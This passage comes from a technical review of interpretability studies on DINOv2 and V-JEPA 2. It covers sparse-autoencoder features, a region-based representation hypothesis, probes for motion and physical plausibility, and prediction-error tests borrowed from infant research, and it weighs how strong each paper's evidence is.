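People use similar cues to judge depth with one eye closed. DINOv2 learned from flat images without distance information, so this is fairly good evidence that prediction without labels can produce features for three-dimensional layout. The division into exactly three families is less certain, because it comes from clusters in a two-dimensional plot and many features responded to a mixture of cues.

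Hundreds of other features were active only on the registers. They seem to represent properties of the whole image, such as lighting, motion blur and artistic style. Only one feature was active exclusively on the class token, and it was active for every image.

### How the geometry departs from the assumption

Training moved the dictionary's directions away from the nearly perpendicular arrangement that the numerical search found. If the linear representation hypothesis were exactly right, they should be close to that arrangement. The finished dictionary had more pairs of similar directions than a random one, and its vectors were concentrated in fewer dimensions. Some features had almost exactly opposite directions, such as those for white shirts and black shirts.

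The autoencoder itself may cause some of this. Its scores can't be negative, so it needs two opposite features to represent a single scale from black to white. Every feature is also an average of real tokens, which confines the dictionary to the region the tokens occupy. Fel and colleagues point out that an autoencoder trained to reduce squared error will devote more features to the directions in which tokens vary most. So the angles between features are indirect evidence about DINOv2.

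The hypothesis also requires each feature to be active only occasionally, but three features were active across the whole dataset. They indicate whether a patch is on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image. The representation is therefore partly dense, although thousands of other features are rarely active.

Fel and colleagues then examined the patch tokens of individual images without the dictionary. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, and set the red, green and blue levels of each patch according to its values along the top three directions. The colours changed smoothly across the image and often followed the outlines of objects. A few directions accounted for most of the variation, so the patch tokens of one image form a connected set with few dimensions.

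Fel and colleagues tested whether position could explain this smoothness, since neighbouring patches have similar coordinates. They trained a linear classifier at each layer to tell which of the 256 positions a token came from. It was almost perfect in the early layers, but its accuracy fell sharply after the eighth. By the last layers, positional information occupied only about two dimensions, enough for a horizontal and a vertical coordinate. These dimensions didn't match the directions in which the patches of an image varied most. When the researchers removed the positional dimensions from the tokens of a rabbit photograph, the colours still changed smoothly.

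This test makes position an unlikely explanation for the smooth colours, although it is a visual comparison on one photograph. Neighbouring patches also tend to show the same fur or sky, and almost any useful representation would give them similar vectors. The smooth colours are therefore weak evidence about whether features are directions.

### Concepts as regions

Fel and colleagues propose instead that a concept is a region near a few archetypes, or extreme examples. They call this the Minkowski representation hypothesis, after an operation that adds two shapes together.

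Suppose a dot on a sheet of paper represents a typical rabbit, and a dot four centimetres to its right represents a typical fox. Every mixture of the two lies on the line between them. A second line runs three centimetres upwards, from "on the left of the photograph" to "on the right of the photograph". Adding each point of the first line to each point of the second gives their Minkowski sum, a rectangle four centimetres wide and three high. The bottom left corner represents a rabbit on the left, and the top right corner a fox on the right. The point one centimetre across and two up represents an animal that is three-quarters rabbit and one-quarter fox, two-thirds of the way from left to right. With a third animal, the first line would become a triangle and the sum could be a prism.

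Under the hypothesis, the archetypes fall into groups, such as animals, positions and colours. Each token is the sum of a few weighted averages, each taken over the archetypes in one group. The weights in each average are never negative and add up to one.

This would change how an interpreter should read and edit features. If "fox" is a direction, moving further to the right on the paper always makes the representation more fox-like, but if it is a region, moving too far overshoots it. From the point one centimetre across, a move of three centimetres reaches the fox side of the rectangle, while a move of ten ends where no DINOv2 token lies. Fel and colleagues suggest that this could explain why steering often stops working, or backfires, when researchers increase its strength. (Holding features at fixed values has also failed in LeWorldModel, a small world model discussed later, though perhaps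 for other reasons.) Fel and colleagues recommend measuring how close a representation is to an archetype and stopping once it gets there.

Recovering the groups would be difficult even if the hypothesis were true, because different sets of shapes can have the same sum. For example, a regular hexagon is the sum of two triangles, one of them upside down, or of three line segments. An interpreter who sees only the hexagon can't tell whether the model combines two sets of three archetypes or three sets of two. Fel and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is general and suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to resolve it.

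### How much of this is hypothesis

The mathematical argument for the hypothesis starts from attention. An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, with positive weights that add up to one, so its output lies in the region between those vectors. The attention layer then applies a linear map to each head's output and adds the results, which gives a point in a Minkowski sum. Fel and colleagues prove this result, which holds for any transformer with standard attention, including supervised ones.

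However, the vectors that a head averages come from the image the model is processing, so the corners of the region change from one image to the next. The hypothesis requires a fixed set of archetypes for the whole model, which the proof doesn't provide. Each of DINOv2's two training objectives compares representations with a list of about 128,000 learned prototypes, which gives some reason to expect a fixed set but doesn't prove that one exists.

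Fel and colleagues also present three observations, which they describe as compatible with the hypothesis and not as proof of it:

- A straight line between two tokens soon leaves the area where real tokens lie, whereas a path through neighbouring tokens stays close to it. The second half of this is true of any geometry, because such a path steps from one real token to the next. The first half is awkward for the simplest version of the hypothesis. A sum of convex regions is itself convex, so a straight line between two of its points should stay inside. The result fits if different tokens use different groups of archetypes, which the definition allows, or if real tokens leave much of the region empty.
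- Weighted averages of only ten archetypes per image reconstruct the tokens about as well as the sparse autoencoder does. But the archetypes are chosen afresh for each image, while the autoencoder has to use one dictionary for all of them.
- After clustering, the archetypes fall into groups that tend to be active together. The hypothesis predicts such groups, though many other kinds of structure would produce them too.

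The evidence against a purely sparse, nearly perpendicular set of directions is therefore stronger than the evidence for this particular replacement.

### What each autoencoder assumes

In *Projecting Assumptions* (March 2025), Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues raise a more general objection. They argue that each type of sparse autoencoder can find only concepts arranged in the way its encoder assumes. Three of the paper's four authors also worked on the DINOv2 dictionary.

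| Autoencoder | When a feature is active | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and JumpReLU | The token is on one side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary can separate each concept from all the others |
| TopK | The feature's score is among the k highest for that token | Concepts differ in direction, and all need the same number of features |
| SpaDE | The token is closer to the feature's prototype than to most others | Distance separates the concepts |

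Suppose a model represents dim, medium and bright light at the points 1, 3 and 5 on a line. A ReLU feature is active on one side of a threshold, so it can isolate dim light (below 2) or bright light (above 4), but no threshold isolates medium light. SpaDE, which Hindupur and colleagues designed to avoid this problem, can isolate medium light by placing a prototype at 3.

They confirmed the effect on artificial data. In one test, they scored each feature with F1, which equals 1 when the feature is active for every example of a concept and for nothing else. On a cluster that no flat boundary could isolate, the best ReLU and JumpReLU features scored no more than 0.5, while SpaDE's best scored 1. In another test, the clusters occupied between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k, the number of active features, was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions.

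Hindupur and colleagues then trained all four types of autoencoder, each with 200 features, on DINOv2 tokens from ten ImageNet classes. SpaDE's best features matched the classes most closely, with a perfect score for four of them, including French horns and gas pumps. The test was easy because the ten classes are very different, and the researchers offer SpaDE as an illustration rather than the best design. But the result shows that the choice of autoencoder affects what a researcher finds in DINOv2.

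The 32,000-feature dictionary used a variant of TopK that fixes only the average number of active features, so some tokens can have more than others. It describes every token as a sum of directions, and would do so even if DINOv2 represented concepts as regions. Likewise, the method that found ten archetypes per image looks for weighted averages of archetypes and will always return some, so neither reconstruction can be used to tell which description is correct.

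### Features particular to DINOv2

Comparing models is another way to learn what label-free training contributes. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained one autoencoder on three models: DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised vision transformer. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all three share 6,144 features. Each training step picks one model at random, computes feature scores from its tokens, and uses those scores to reconstruct the tokens of all three models.

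To measure how widely the models share a feature, Thasarathan and colleagues count how often it is active for each model and convert the counts into proportions p₁, p₂ and p₃. They then calculate the entropy,

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃) / log 3.

A feature has an entropy of 1 if it is active equally often for all three models, about 0.63 if it is active equally often for only two, and 0 if it is active for only one. More than 1,000 features were at the top of this scale. A second group was centred on about 0.6, and very few features were below 0.2.

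Some of those few features were active only for DINOv2 and responded to lines converging on a vanishing point, scenes seen at an angle from the left or right, ground sloping uphill, and the corners and top faces of boxes. Thasarathan and colleagues attribute them to DINOv2's training, which rewards the model for predicting hidden patches and for representing different crops of an image consistently. The features for converging lines are also consistent with the perspective family in the larger dictionary, which makes both findings more credible.

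The three models differ in their training images as well as their training objectives. The other two may still encode viewpoint in a form that the shared dictionary doesn't capture. Training a probe for viewing angle on each model would test this more directly.

Thasarathan and colleagues also compared the shared dictionary with autoencoders trained on each model separately. Only 26% of DINOv2's features in the shared dictionary had a close match (a cosine above 0.5) in the dictionary trained on DINOv2 alone, compared with 38% for the supervised model. Both dictionaries used the same type of autoencoder, so the autoencoder's training objective also affects which features a researcher finds.

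### Testing features against human annotations

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared features with existing human labels for images, rather than relying on the images that activate a feature most. The labels covered 312 attributes of birds, such as a striped breast, and 80 kinds of object in everyday scenes. The team trained four types of autoencoder on the class tokens of CLIP and a small DINOv2 model, with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 features.

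For each label, Klotz and colleagues looked for the single feature, or the group of up to three, whose activity matched it best. Larger dictionaries are more likely to contain a good match by chance, and scores rose with size even for an autoencoder with random weights. They therefore subtracted from each score the score of a random autoencoder of the same size.

Groups of features matched the labels better than single features. For bird attributes, the advantage of groups was greater with DINOv2 than with CLIP, and DINOv2's single-feature scores stayed low at every dictionary size. A single feature in these dictionaries therefore seldom corresponds to an attribute that a birdwatcher would name.

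A match can also be misleading. One feature matched to "sports ball" was active for tennis scenes, including one with no visible ball. To detect such errors, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of images that differ in one respect. They produced 2,933 usable pairs in which a bird gains one attribute and loses another, and 2,534 in which an object disappears from a scene. They estimate that up to about 10% of the bird pairs still contain faulty edits.

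The score for this test is the net share of pairs in which the features for the added attribute switch on, plus the net share in which those for the removed attribute switch off. If an edit replaces a plain breast with a striped one, and the "striped" features switch on in a net 30% of pairs and the "plain" features switch off in a net 20%, the score is 0.5.

With TopK autoencoders on DINOv2, the score for birds peaked at 256 to 512 features and then fell, although the match with the labels kept improving up to 2,048. So a better statistical match didn't always mean that the features responded to the attribute itself. But the decline was mild on everyday scenes, and Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn several nested dictionaries, scored highest at the largest sizes.

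These results are only indirect evidence about the 32,000-feature dictionary. It was trained on patches as well as class tokens, and on far more images, so it may support more features. But its size also allows many more chance matches. A few convincing example images are weak evidence for the name of any one feature unless a random dictionary of the same size does clearly worse.

Tests that avoid human labels also have problems. The monosemanticity score, a common measure, is high when the images that activate a feature resemble one another. Klotz and colleagues found in their CLIP experiments that it hardly distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) relies partly on this score to judge whether features form hierarchies, such as roosters within chickens within birds. Its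 findings about which features are active together don't depend on the score. In both DINOv2 and CLIP, specific features tended to weaken or replace general ones, so a photograph of a rooster might activate "rooster" but not "bird". An inactive "bird" feature is therefore poor evidence that the representation contains no bird.

A test against human annotations can identify only the features that somebody has labeled. No list of bird attributes or household objects includes "grass in a photograph that also contains a rabbit", so such a test would miss the "Elsewhere" features.

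## Looking for physics inside V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2

A probe tests for a property that researchers choose in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of features that they name afterwards. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) uses probes to look inside two video encoders for an object's speed, its direction of motion, and whether what happens to it is physically possible.

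They asked whether the encoders resemble a physics simulator, which keeps a short list of variables such as velocity and reuses them in every calculation. They concluded that the encoders don't, and that information about motion is spread over many dimensions and specific to each task. They have good evidence about where in the network this information becomes readable, but much weaker evidence about its form, nearly all of which depends on what probes can read.

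### Models, probes and videos

V-JEPA 2 is a JEPA, and VideoMAE-v2 is a masked autoencoder for video. Joseph and colleagues froze both models and studied only the encoders. The Large version of V-JEPA 2, which they examined most closely, has 24 layers. It cuts a 16-frame clip into 1,568 tokens, each covering 16 by 16 pixels over two consecutive frames, and represents each token with 1,024 numbers.

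The study trained two kinds of probe at every layer. The linear probe averages all the tokens of a clip into one vector and takes weighted sums of its entries, so it can find only information that is already in a simple form. The attentive probe keeps the tokens separate and combines them with attention and a small network. It can use information that averaging would destroy, but it may also compute part of the answer itself.

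The first set of videos was IntPhys, a collection of computer-generated scenes in matched pairs. One video of each pair is possible. In the other, an object vanishes or appears from nowhere, changes shape (a cube becomes a cone), or suddenly reverses its path. The two videos differ only at a single moment, so colour and texture don't give the answer away. The probe has to label each video as possible or impossible, and guessing would be right half the time. (A model's own prediction error can also separate these videos without a probe, as the next section describes.)

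For exact measurements, Joseph and colleagues also simulated a ball rolling without friction under a fixed overhead camera. They made 392 clips, one for each combination of eight directions, seven speeds and seven starting positions. In another 280 clips, the ball started from rest and accelerated at a constant rate.

### The Physics Emergence Zone

Probes on the early layers of V-JEPA 2 score about 50% on IntPhys, little better than chance. About a third of the way through the encoder, accuracy jumps to between 85% and 95%. It peaks in the middle third and then declines towards the output. Joseph and colleagues call the jump the Physics Emergence Zone. It occurs at the same relative depth in all three sizes of V-JEPA 2 they tested, and for all three kinds of violation. The largest VideoMAE-v2 shows a similar rise, but the smaller versions don't show it reliably.

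For the rolling ball, speed can be read from the earliest layers, but direction can be read reliably only at the zone. Intuitively, a rough measure of local change is enough to estimate speed, because a ball rolling left changes the picture as much as one rolling right at the same speed. Estimating direction requires comparing the ball's earlier and later positions.

The early layers contain some information about direction, but it is fragmented and tied to particular places in the frame. In the Large model, direction starts to become decodable from single tokens between layers 7 and 8. From about that depth, a probe trained on one half of the frame also works on the other half.

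Each layer computes everything from the output of the layers before it, so it can't contain information about a clip that they lacked. "Emergence" therefore means that information reaches a form a simple probe can read. Joseph and colleagues illustrate this with another experiment, in which they trained a new predictor on each layer's vectors and tested whether its errors distinguished possible from impossible videos. The middle layers worked best, but even the first layer worked well, probably because the predictor could do the missing processing itself.

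The zone appears only for some tasks. Probes for ImageNet classes, the number of objects in a scene, and the type of action in a video show no jump at one third of the depth. Probes for whether a video's frames are in the wrong order do show one, which suggests that the zone is where the encoder combines information across time.

Other groups have reproduced the rise but not always the decline in the last layers. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026) found that IntPhys accuracy rises at intermediate depth in V-JEPA 2. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) used two newer benchmarks and probed at four depths. On IntPhys2, the probe has to rank two possible clips above two impossible ones, which happens by chance one time in six. A small nonlinear probe ranked the clips correctly for 16% of scenes at a quarter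 of V-JEPA 2's depth and 54% at three quarters. On Minimal Video Pairs, where both videos of a pair must be labelled correctly, accuracy rose from 52% at a quarter of the model's depth to 86% at the final layer.

Joseph and colleagues also found that acceleration can be read early in the model, and they take this as evidence that the model doesn't derive it from velocity. The clips can't establish this, because every accelerating ball starts from rest and moves for the same length of time. Doubling the acceleration therefore also doubles the average speed and the distance travelled, so a probe could score well on acceleration by reading either speed or distance. A better test would use clips with the same average speed but different accelerations.

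### Do motion and plausibility share variables?

A simulator would use the same variable for a ball's direction to move the ball and to check whether its path is possible. Joseph and colleagues looked for such sharing by comparing the parts of the representation that different probes use. They trained many probes for each property, took the subspace spanned by the probes' weights (the set of all their weighted sums), and measured the angles between subspaces. An angle of 0 degrees means two subspaces share a direction, and 90 degrees means they are perpendicular.

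From the zone onwards, through most of the Large encoder, the angle between the direction and plausibility subspaces averaged 69 to 75 degrees, and the angle between the speed and plausibility subspaces averaged 80 to 83 degrees. The direction subspace contained only 7 to 13% of the plausibility subspace, about as much as a random subspace of the same size would. In a space of 1,024 dimensions, a random subspace with k dimensions contains, on average, k/1,024 of any other subspace. The direction subspace had 66 to 136 dimensions in these layers, which gives 6 to 13%.

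This doesn't rule out reuse, although Joseph and colleagues conclude that it does. Suppose a ball passes behind a screen, and a network represents the event with three numbers. The first is +1 if the ball was moving right before the screen and −1 if it was moving left. The second gives the same information for the ball's motion after the screen. The third is the product of the other two, so it is +1 if the ball kept its direction and −1 if it reversed. Direction occupies the first two axes and plausibility the third, so their subspaces are exactly perpendicular, yet the network computes plausibility entirely from direction. Perpendicular subspaces show that the two properties are stored separately, but not how the network computed either one.

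### Suppressing local attention

A more direct experiment changed the network's computation. In the zone, some attention heads begin to attend mainly to tokens nearby in space and time, while others still attend to tokens across the clip. Joseph and colleagues blocked the short-range attention in these layers only, by setting the attention weights between nearby tokens to zero and rescaling the rest.

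The table shows some of the results. Spatial distances are in patches on a 14 by 14 grid, and one time step is two frames. R² is the share of the variance that a probe explains, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

| Attention blocked in the zone | Direction (R²) | IntPhys | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Within 7 patches | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
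| Within 1 time step | 0.94 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Within 3 time steps | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Within 3 patches and 1 time step | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

Blocking local attention in both space and time made direction almost unreadable and greatly reduced accuracy on IntPhys, but barely changed accuracy on ImageNet. This is the best causal evidence in the study, and it evidently means that the later layers need local attention for direction to be readable from them. The damage isn't general, although a task with still images was likely to suffer less anyway.

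Joseph and colleagues infer that direction and plausibility depend on a shared mechanism, but the table only partly supports this. Blocking three time steps reduced plausibility to about chance but left direction at 0.83. Blocking three patches and one time step together nearly eliminated direction, while blocking seven patches alone barely affected it, yet plausibility was about the same in both cases (61.7% and 62.2%). If one mechanism produced both, they should fall together, so partly overlapping mechanisms seem more likely.

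Blocking the same attention in other layers would show whether the zone is special. It would also help to compare the original probes with retrained ones, since it is unclear from the study whether the researchers retrained them after blocking attention. If they kept the old probes, a drop in their performance could mean that the information had moved to other directions rather than disappeared.

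### Counting directions by removing them

How many directions in the representation carry a property? Joseph and colleagues estimated this by repeated removal:

1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Remove the part of every vector that lies along the probe's weights.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until the probes fail.

In the zone, this took about 20 rounds for plausibility and gave 40 to 50 features for direction. The number of direction features rose to as many as 80 near the output. The paper concludes that the encoder spreads these properties over many dimensions.

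But removal can overcount the directions a network uses for a property. Suppose a network's representation has two entries, (u + n, n), where u is the property of interest and n is something unrelated with the same variance. The network writes u along only one direction, the first entry. The best probe subtracts the second entry from the first and recovers u exactly, so its weights are (1, −1). Removing that direction leaves only the sum of the entries, u + 2n, from which a second probe can still explain 20% of the variance in u.

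The example also shows that the count depends on the stopping rule. The count is one if the procedure stops when R² falls below 0.3, and two if it stops below 0.1. Joseph and colleagues give both thresholds for direction, in different parts of the study. Their counts vary with the threshold and are not stable even at 0.1. At layer 8, one analysis gives direction 136 dimensions (68 probes with two outputs each), while another stopped after 25 probes. In each of the last four layers the count is exactly 400, which looks like a limit built into the procedure. The figures therefore show that traces of direction remain in dozens of dimensions, but not how many of those dimensions the network needs.

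The count was much lower for a smaller model. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) applied the same method to the base version of the original VideoMAE, using the 360 labelled videos in IntPhys. Accuracy at judging plausibility fell to near chance after two or three removals. But it started at only 70% in the best layer, so it had less far to fall. The first layer reached 69.8%, which suggests that fairly simple visual cues can account for some success on IntPhys.

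Joseph and colleagues also looked at individual neurons in the zone and found that many respond most to one direction of motion and less and less to directions further from it. Their preferred directions cover the full circle, so a plot of them forms a ring, though the pattern is disorganized in the first layer. Neurons in a motion-sensitive area of the primate brain represent direction in a similar way.

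Either a compact code or a spread-out one could produce the ring. Suppose a network stored only two variables, the cosine and sine of the angle of motion, and each neuron mixed them in different proportions. A neuron that weighted the cosine by 0.6 and the sine by 0.8 would respond most at 53 degrees, and neurons with other weights would respond most at other angles, together forming a ring. The case against a compact code therefore depends mainly on the removal counts and the steering experiment.

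### Steering, with a probe as the judge

Joseph and colleagues tried to steer the ball's direction to a chosen angle by editing the vectors at layer 8. In the main text, they report that editing along one probe direction left an error of more than 80 degrees, while editing along all of them reduced it to less than half a degree. They contrast this with language models, in which a single direction can often control a behaviour such as refusing a request.

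The appendix describes a stricter test with a weaker result. The researchers trained a series of steering probes on 240 videos and a separate judging probe on another 103. They then edited the vectors of those 103 videos so that all the steering probes would read 90 degrees. Before the edit, the judging probe's readings were off target by an average of 82.9 degrees. Edits based on one to five probes left the error above 50 degrees, and 20 probes reduced it to 11.9. The half-degree figure does not appear there. If the steering probes judged their own edit, the error should be close to zero, because the edit is calculated to make them read the target angle.

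The test in the appendix measured the edit's effect with a probe, not with V-JEPA 2's own prediction. The abstract of the version at the machine learning conference ICML, also titled *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, accordingly refers to changing "the decoded direction". The experiment shows that editing many directions can change what a new probe reads, but not that V-JEPA 2 would then predict a ball moving the other way, which is what steering is supposed to establish. To test that, a researcher would have to run the edited vectors through the remaining layers and the predictor, then compare the output with the prediction for a ball that really moved at 90 degrees.

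This also weakens the contrast with language models. The evidence that steering has made a language model refuse a request is the text it produces, while the equivalent evidence in V-JEPA 2 would be a predicted vector.

The weak effect of single directions may also come from the choice of direction. In the example with the entries (u + n, n), the probe's weights are (1, −1), but a change in u moves the vector along (1, 0). Editing along the weights would therefore change n as well. A simple alternative is to add the difference between the average vector for balls moving up and the average for balls moving right. Joseph and colleagues don't report trying this, so a better-chosen single direction might work better than their result suggests.

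Alam used a single direction for plausibility and reports complete success, but with a weaker test. Alam took the direction from a probe at layer 5 and used the same probe to measure the result. Adding enough of the direction made the probe classify every test video as impossible, and subtracting it made the probe classify them all as possible. Adding or subtracting enough of a probe's own weight vector always has this effect. Alam also found that edits at layers 6 to 11 did nothing, and concludes that the physics is localized in the earlier layers. But the network computes layer 5 before those layers, so the edits couldn't have changed the probe's output.

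### What simple baselines can do in clean scenes

The rolling-ball clips have one object, a plain floor and a fixed camera. In *CALIPER*, Mehta and Baviskar (2026) show that scenes like these can make almost any representation look good. They simulated a puck striking a box of unknown mass and friction. They showed a model two complete collisions and a third up to the moment of contact. A linear readout then predicted how far the box would slide. The table gives R² over 2,000 simulated episodes.

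| Representation | Fixed camera, clean scene | Varied camera, lighting and clutter |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 0.995 | 0.974 |
| VideoMAE | 0.994 | 0.912 |
| DINOv2 | 0.980 | 0.673 |
| Raw pixels | 0.996 | 0.861 |
| Untrained vision transformer | 0.977 | 0.476 |
| Speed of the strike only | 0.524 | 0.514 |

In the clean scene, raw pixels matched V-JEPA 2, and a network with random weights was only slightly worse. With a fixed camera, the distance a box slides corresponds to a fixed pattern of pixels, which almost any representation preserves. When the camera, lighting and clutter changed from clip to clip, V-JEPA 2 was clearly ahead, and the untrained network did no better than predictions from the speed of the strike alone. This is encouraging evidence, which the clean scene could not have provided, that V-JEPA 2 has learned something useful about motion.

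Joseph and colleagues report no results for raw pixels or an untrained network. This omission matters most for speed, because probes can already read it from the first layers, where they may be detecting only how much the picture changes. The result for direction is less likely to come from a simple shortcut in the pixels, since such a shortcut should be readable from V-JEPA 2's early layers, and the same probes do much worse there. In CLEVRER, a set of videos with several moving objects, direction also becomes more readable at the zone, although the probes explain far less of the variance than they do for the single ball.

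Control tasks, an idea from research on language models, test whether a probe is powerful enough to produce a good score by itself. When Punzo and colleagues retrained their attentive probe with random labels, its score on Minimal Video Pairs with V-JEPA 2 fell from 94% to 9%. Any probe should fail this test, because random training labels contain nothing that could help with new videos, so the control mainly rules out leaks between training and test data. A more demanding version would give each object shape a random label, keep those labels for the test videos, and measure how easily the probe learned them. High accuracy would suggest that the probe can learn almost anything from the representation.

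Their tests with altered videos are more informative. Shuffling the frames reduced the score from 94% to 64%, and repeating a single frame reduced it to 22%, so the probe does use changes over time. On IntPhys2, however, shuffling didn't change the attentive probe's score with V-JEPA 2.1, the successor to V-JEPA 2, so that score can't depend on the order of events.

Probes have also had less success with force in real video. Tristram, Killeen and Navab (2026), in *Can Visual World Models See Force?*, probed 13 models with recordings of people and robots handling objects. Most representations revealed when a gripper was touching something, but not how hard it was pushing. Even the best model, V-JEPA 2.1, explained at most 17% of the variance in force. On the same gripper-camera clips from one of the datasets, VideoMAE-v2 did slightly worse than always predicting the average. Some of the shortfall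 may come from the videos, because two doors can swing open in the same way but need different forces.

### Readable is not the same as used

*What Can Latent World Models Know?* by Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) addresses both problems by measuring what the input reveals and whether the model uses it. They built a simulation in which a robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag (how quickly they slow down) and stiffness. To estimate how much the input reveals, they trained a separate network to recover these properties from the raw observations. They then trained small JEPAs and used a linear probe to test whether a property was readable, and a slope ratio to test whether the model's forecasts depended on it correctly. The ratio is 1 for a perfect model, but 0.2 if extra drag shortens the real glide by 10 centimetres and the forecast glide by only 2.

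What a probe could read depended strongly on what the model had to predict. For stiffness, R² was about zero when the model received touch signals but didn't have to predict them, 0.43 when it predicted touch without receiving it, and 0.50 when it did both. The pattern was the same with recordings from a real robot. A probe read the current force from an untrained network with an R² of 0.91, because force was among the network's inputs. R² fell to −0.16 after the network was trained to predict only visual representations, but was 0.88 when it also had to predict pose and force. Training a JEPA can therefore make a property unreadable even when the input contains it. V-JEPA 2 predicts only representations of video, so a property that makes little difference to them, such as stiffness, may be hard to read for the same reason.

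How well a probe could recover a property did not reliably show whether the model used it. One model's forecasts of a free glide shortened with drag at almost exactly the right rate, with a slope ratio of 1.04, although a linear probe recovered drag far less well than the separate network did. Another model had extra training targets that made the hidden properties easier to read. A probe could recover drag from it almost perfectly during glides, but the model wrongly forecast longer glides when drag was higher. These models have only about five million parameters and model a two-dimensional world, so the size of the effect in V-JEPA 2 could be quite different.

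Esmati and colleagues found a similar mismatch in WAN, a model that generates video by gradually removing noise. Its representations distinguished possible from impossible videos better than those of V-JEPA 2 Large, with an average accuracy of 81% against 71%. Plausibility was easiest to read from block 22 of 30. But when they added noise to one block at a time during generation, the plausibility of the finished video depended most on early blocks, around 3 to 5. They also used a probe to score those videos, so this is not a clean measure of physical accuracy. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that V-JEPA 2 does most of its physics processing in the Physics Emergence Zone, where probes first succeed.

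## Prediction error as a signal the model supplies itself

A JEPA has no class score, but its prediction error is a single number that measures how far the predicted representation is from the representation of the input that follows. Researchers call this number surprise. Anyone with the trained encoder and predictor can compute it without labels, and without a probe that might learn part of the answer itself. Surprise can show that a video departed from the model's prediction, but not what was unexpected. It can also be low because the encoder left out the detail that mattered.

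### A test borrowed from infant research

Psychologists can't ask infants what they know about physics, so they measure how long infants look at things. In a violation-of-expectation test, an infant sees two scenes that are alike except that one is impossible. In the impossible scene, a ball might roll behind a screen and be gone when the screen drops. If infants look longer at that scene, psychologists infer that they expected the ball to be there. Many six-month-olds react this way, and by age one almost all children understand that hidden objects still exist, according to Quanta Magazine (2025).

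Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, gave a similar test to V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. They froze the model and computed its surprise as follows:

1. Take a window of (usually) 16 frames. Encode the first few, which are the context, and have the predictor output vectors for the rest.
2. Pass the whole window through the target encoder and keep its vectors for the frames after the context.
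3. Measure the absolute differences between the two sets of vectors.
4. Move the window forward by two frames and repeat to the end of the video.

In symbols, the surprise of one window is

S = ‖p(f(context)) − g(future)‖₁,

where f is the context encoder, p the predictor and g(future) the target encoder's vectors for the later frames. The surprise of the whole video is either the average or the maximum over its windows.

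Garrido and colleagues found that average surprise works better for matched pairs of videos and maximum surprise works better for single videos. Suppose an impossible clip of a plain scene has surprises of 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4, while its possible twin stays at 0.4 throughout. The impossible clip has the higher average, 0.45 against 0.40. But a possible clip of a cluttered scene might stay at 0.5 throughout because clutter is hard to predict. Its average would be higher than the impossible clip's, although its maximum would still be lower, 0.5 against 0.6.

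### V-JEPA's results on matched pairs

A matched pair is scored as correct if V-JEPA's prediction error is higher for the impossible clip, so chance accuracy is 50%. V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, the simulated videos that Joseph and colleagues later used to train probes. It scored 66% on GRASP, a simulated dataset that covers more physical properties, and 62% on InfLevel-lab, which consists of real videos.

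The averages combine very different results for different properties. Garrido and colleagues compared five smaller V-JEPA models with 20 untrained networks. On GRASP, the trained models scored 98% for support (an object without a platform under it should fall), 75% for gravity and 71% for object permanence. They did not do significantly better than untrained networks on colour changes, collisions or objects passing through each other. On InfLevel-lab, only object permanence showed a significant gain. The other two properties require information from an earlier clip, such as whether a cup has a bottom, but V-JEPA processes only three or four seconds of video at a time.

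The training videos also affect which events produce high prediction error. Models trained on only 128 hours of instructional video scored above 70% on every IntPhys property, while those trained solely on short clips of hand movements scored near chance.

VideoMAE-v2, which predicts pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks under the same procedure. Garrido and colleagues conclude that predicting in a learned representation space makes the difference. The comparison is weak evidence, because the two models learned from different videos. A low score also needn't mean the encoder lacks the information, since probes can decode plausibility from the largest VideoMAE-v2. Pixel error includes the error from every unpredictable texture and shadow, which could easily outweigh the error from a missing ball.

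The study also tested Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, language models that accept video. They have no prediction error for video, so the researchers showed them both clips and asked which was impossible. Both models scored close to chance. Gemini declined to choose in 10 to 15% of cases, which the researchers counted as errors. Both models date from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

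### How small the differences are

For object permanence on IntPhys, V-JEPA's average surprise was about 0.57 for impossible videos and 0.56 for possible ones. The difference within a pair averaged 0.008, half the standard deviation among possible videos (0.016). Comparing surprise within matched pairs works because it cancels out nearly everything else that makes a video hard to predict.

Surprise is a much less accurate signal without a matched clip. On IntPhys's larger private test set, the error rate on matched pairs was below 0.3% for all three properties. When Garrido and colleagues compared unmatched videos, a random possible video had a higher average surprise than a random impossible one 37 to 39% of the time. Using the maximum surprise instead of the average reduced this to between 19 and 30%, slightly better than people (24 to 38%). This loss of accuracy matters in practice because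 a robot's camera never records a matched version of events in which nothing went wrong.

The result also depends on the length of the context. For each model, Garrido and colleagues chose the length that gave the best score on each property. Their scores for V-JEPA are therefore its best, and a user who didn't know in advance which property would be violated might get lower ones. A fixed context of two frames reduced V-JEPA's scores only slightly, though GRASP scores varied a good deal with context length. On IntPhys, Garrido and colleagues avoided choosing a length by taking the lowest surprise over all context lengths. This also removed some false alarms, such as the spike in surprise when an ordinary object enters the scene.

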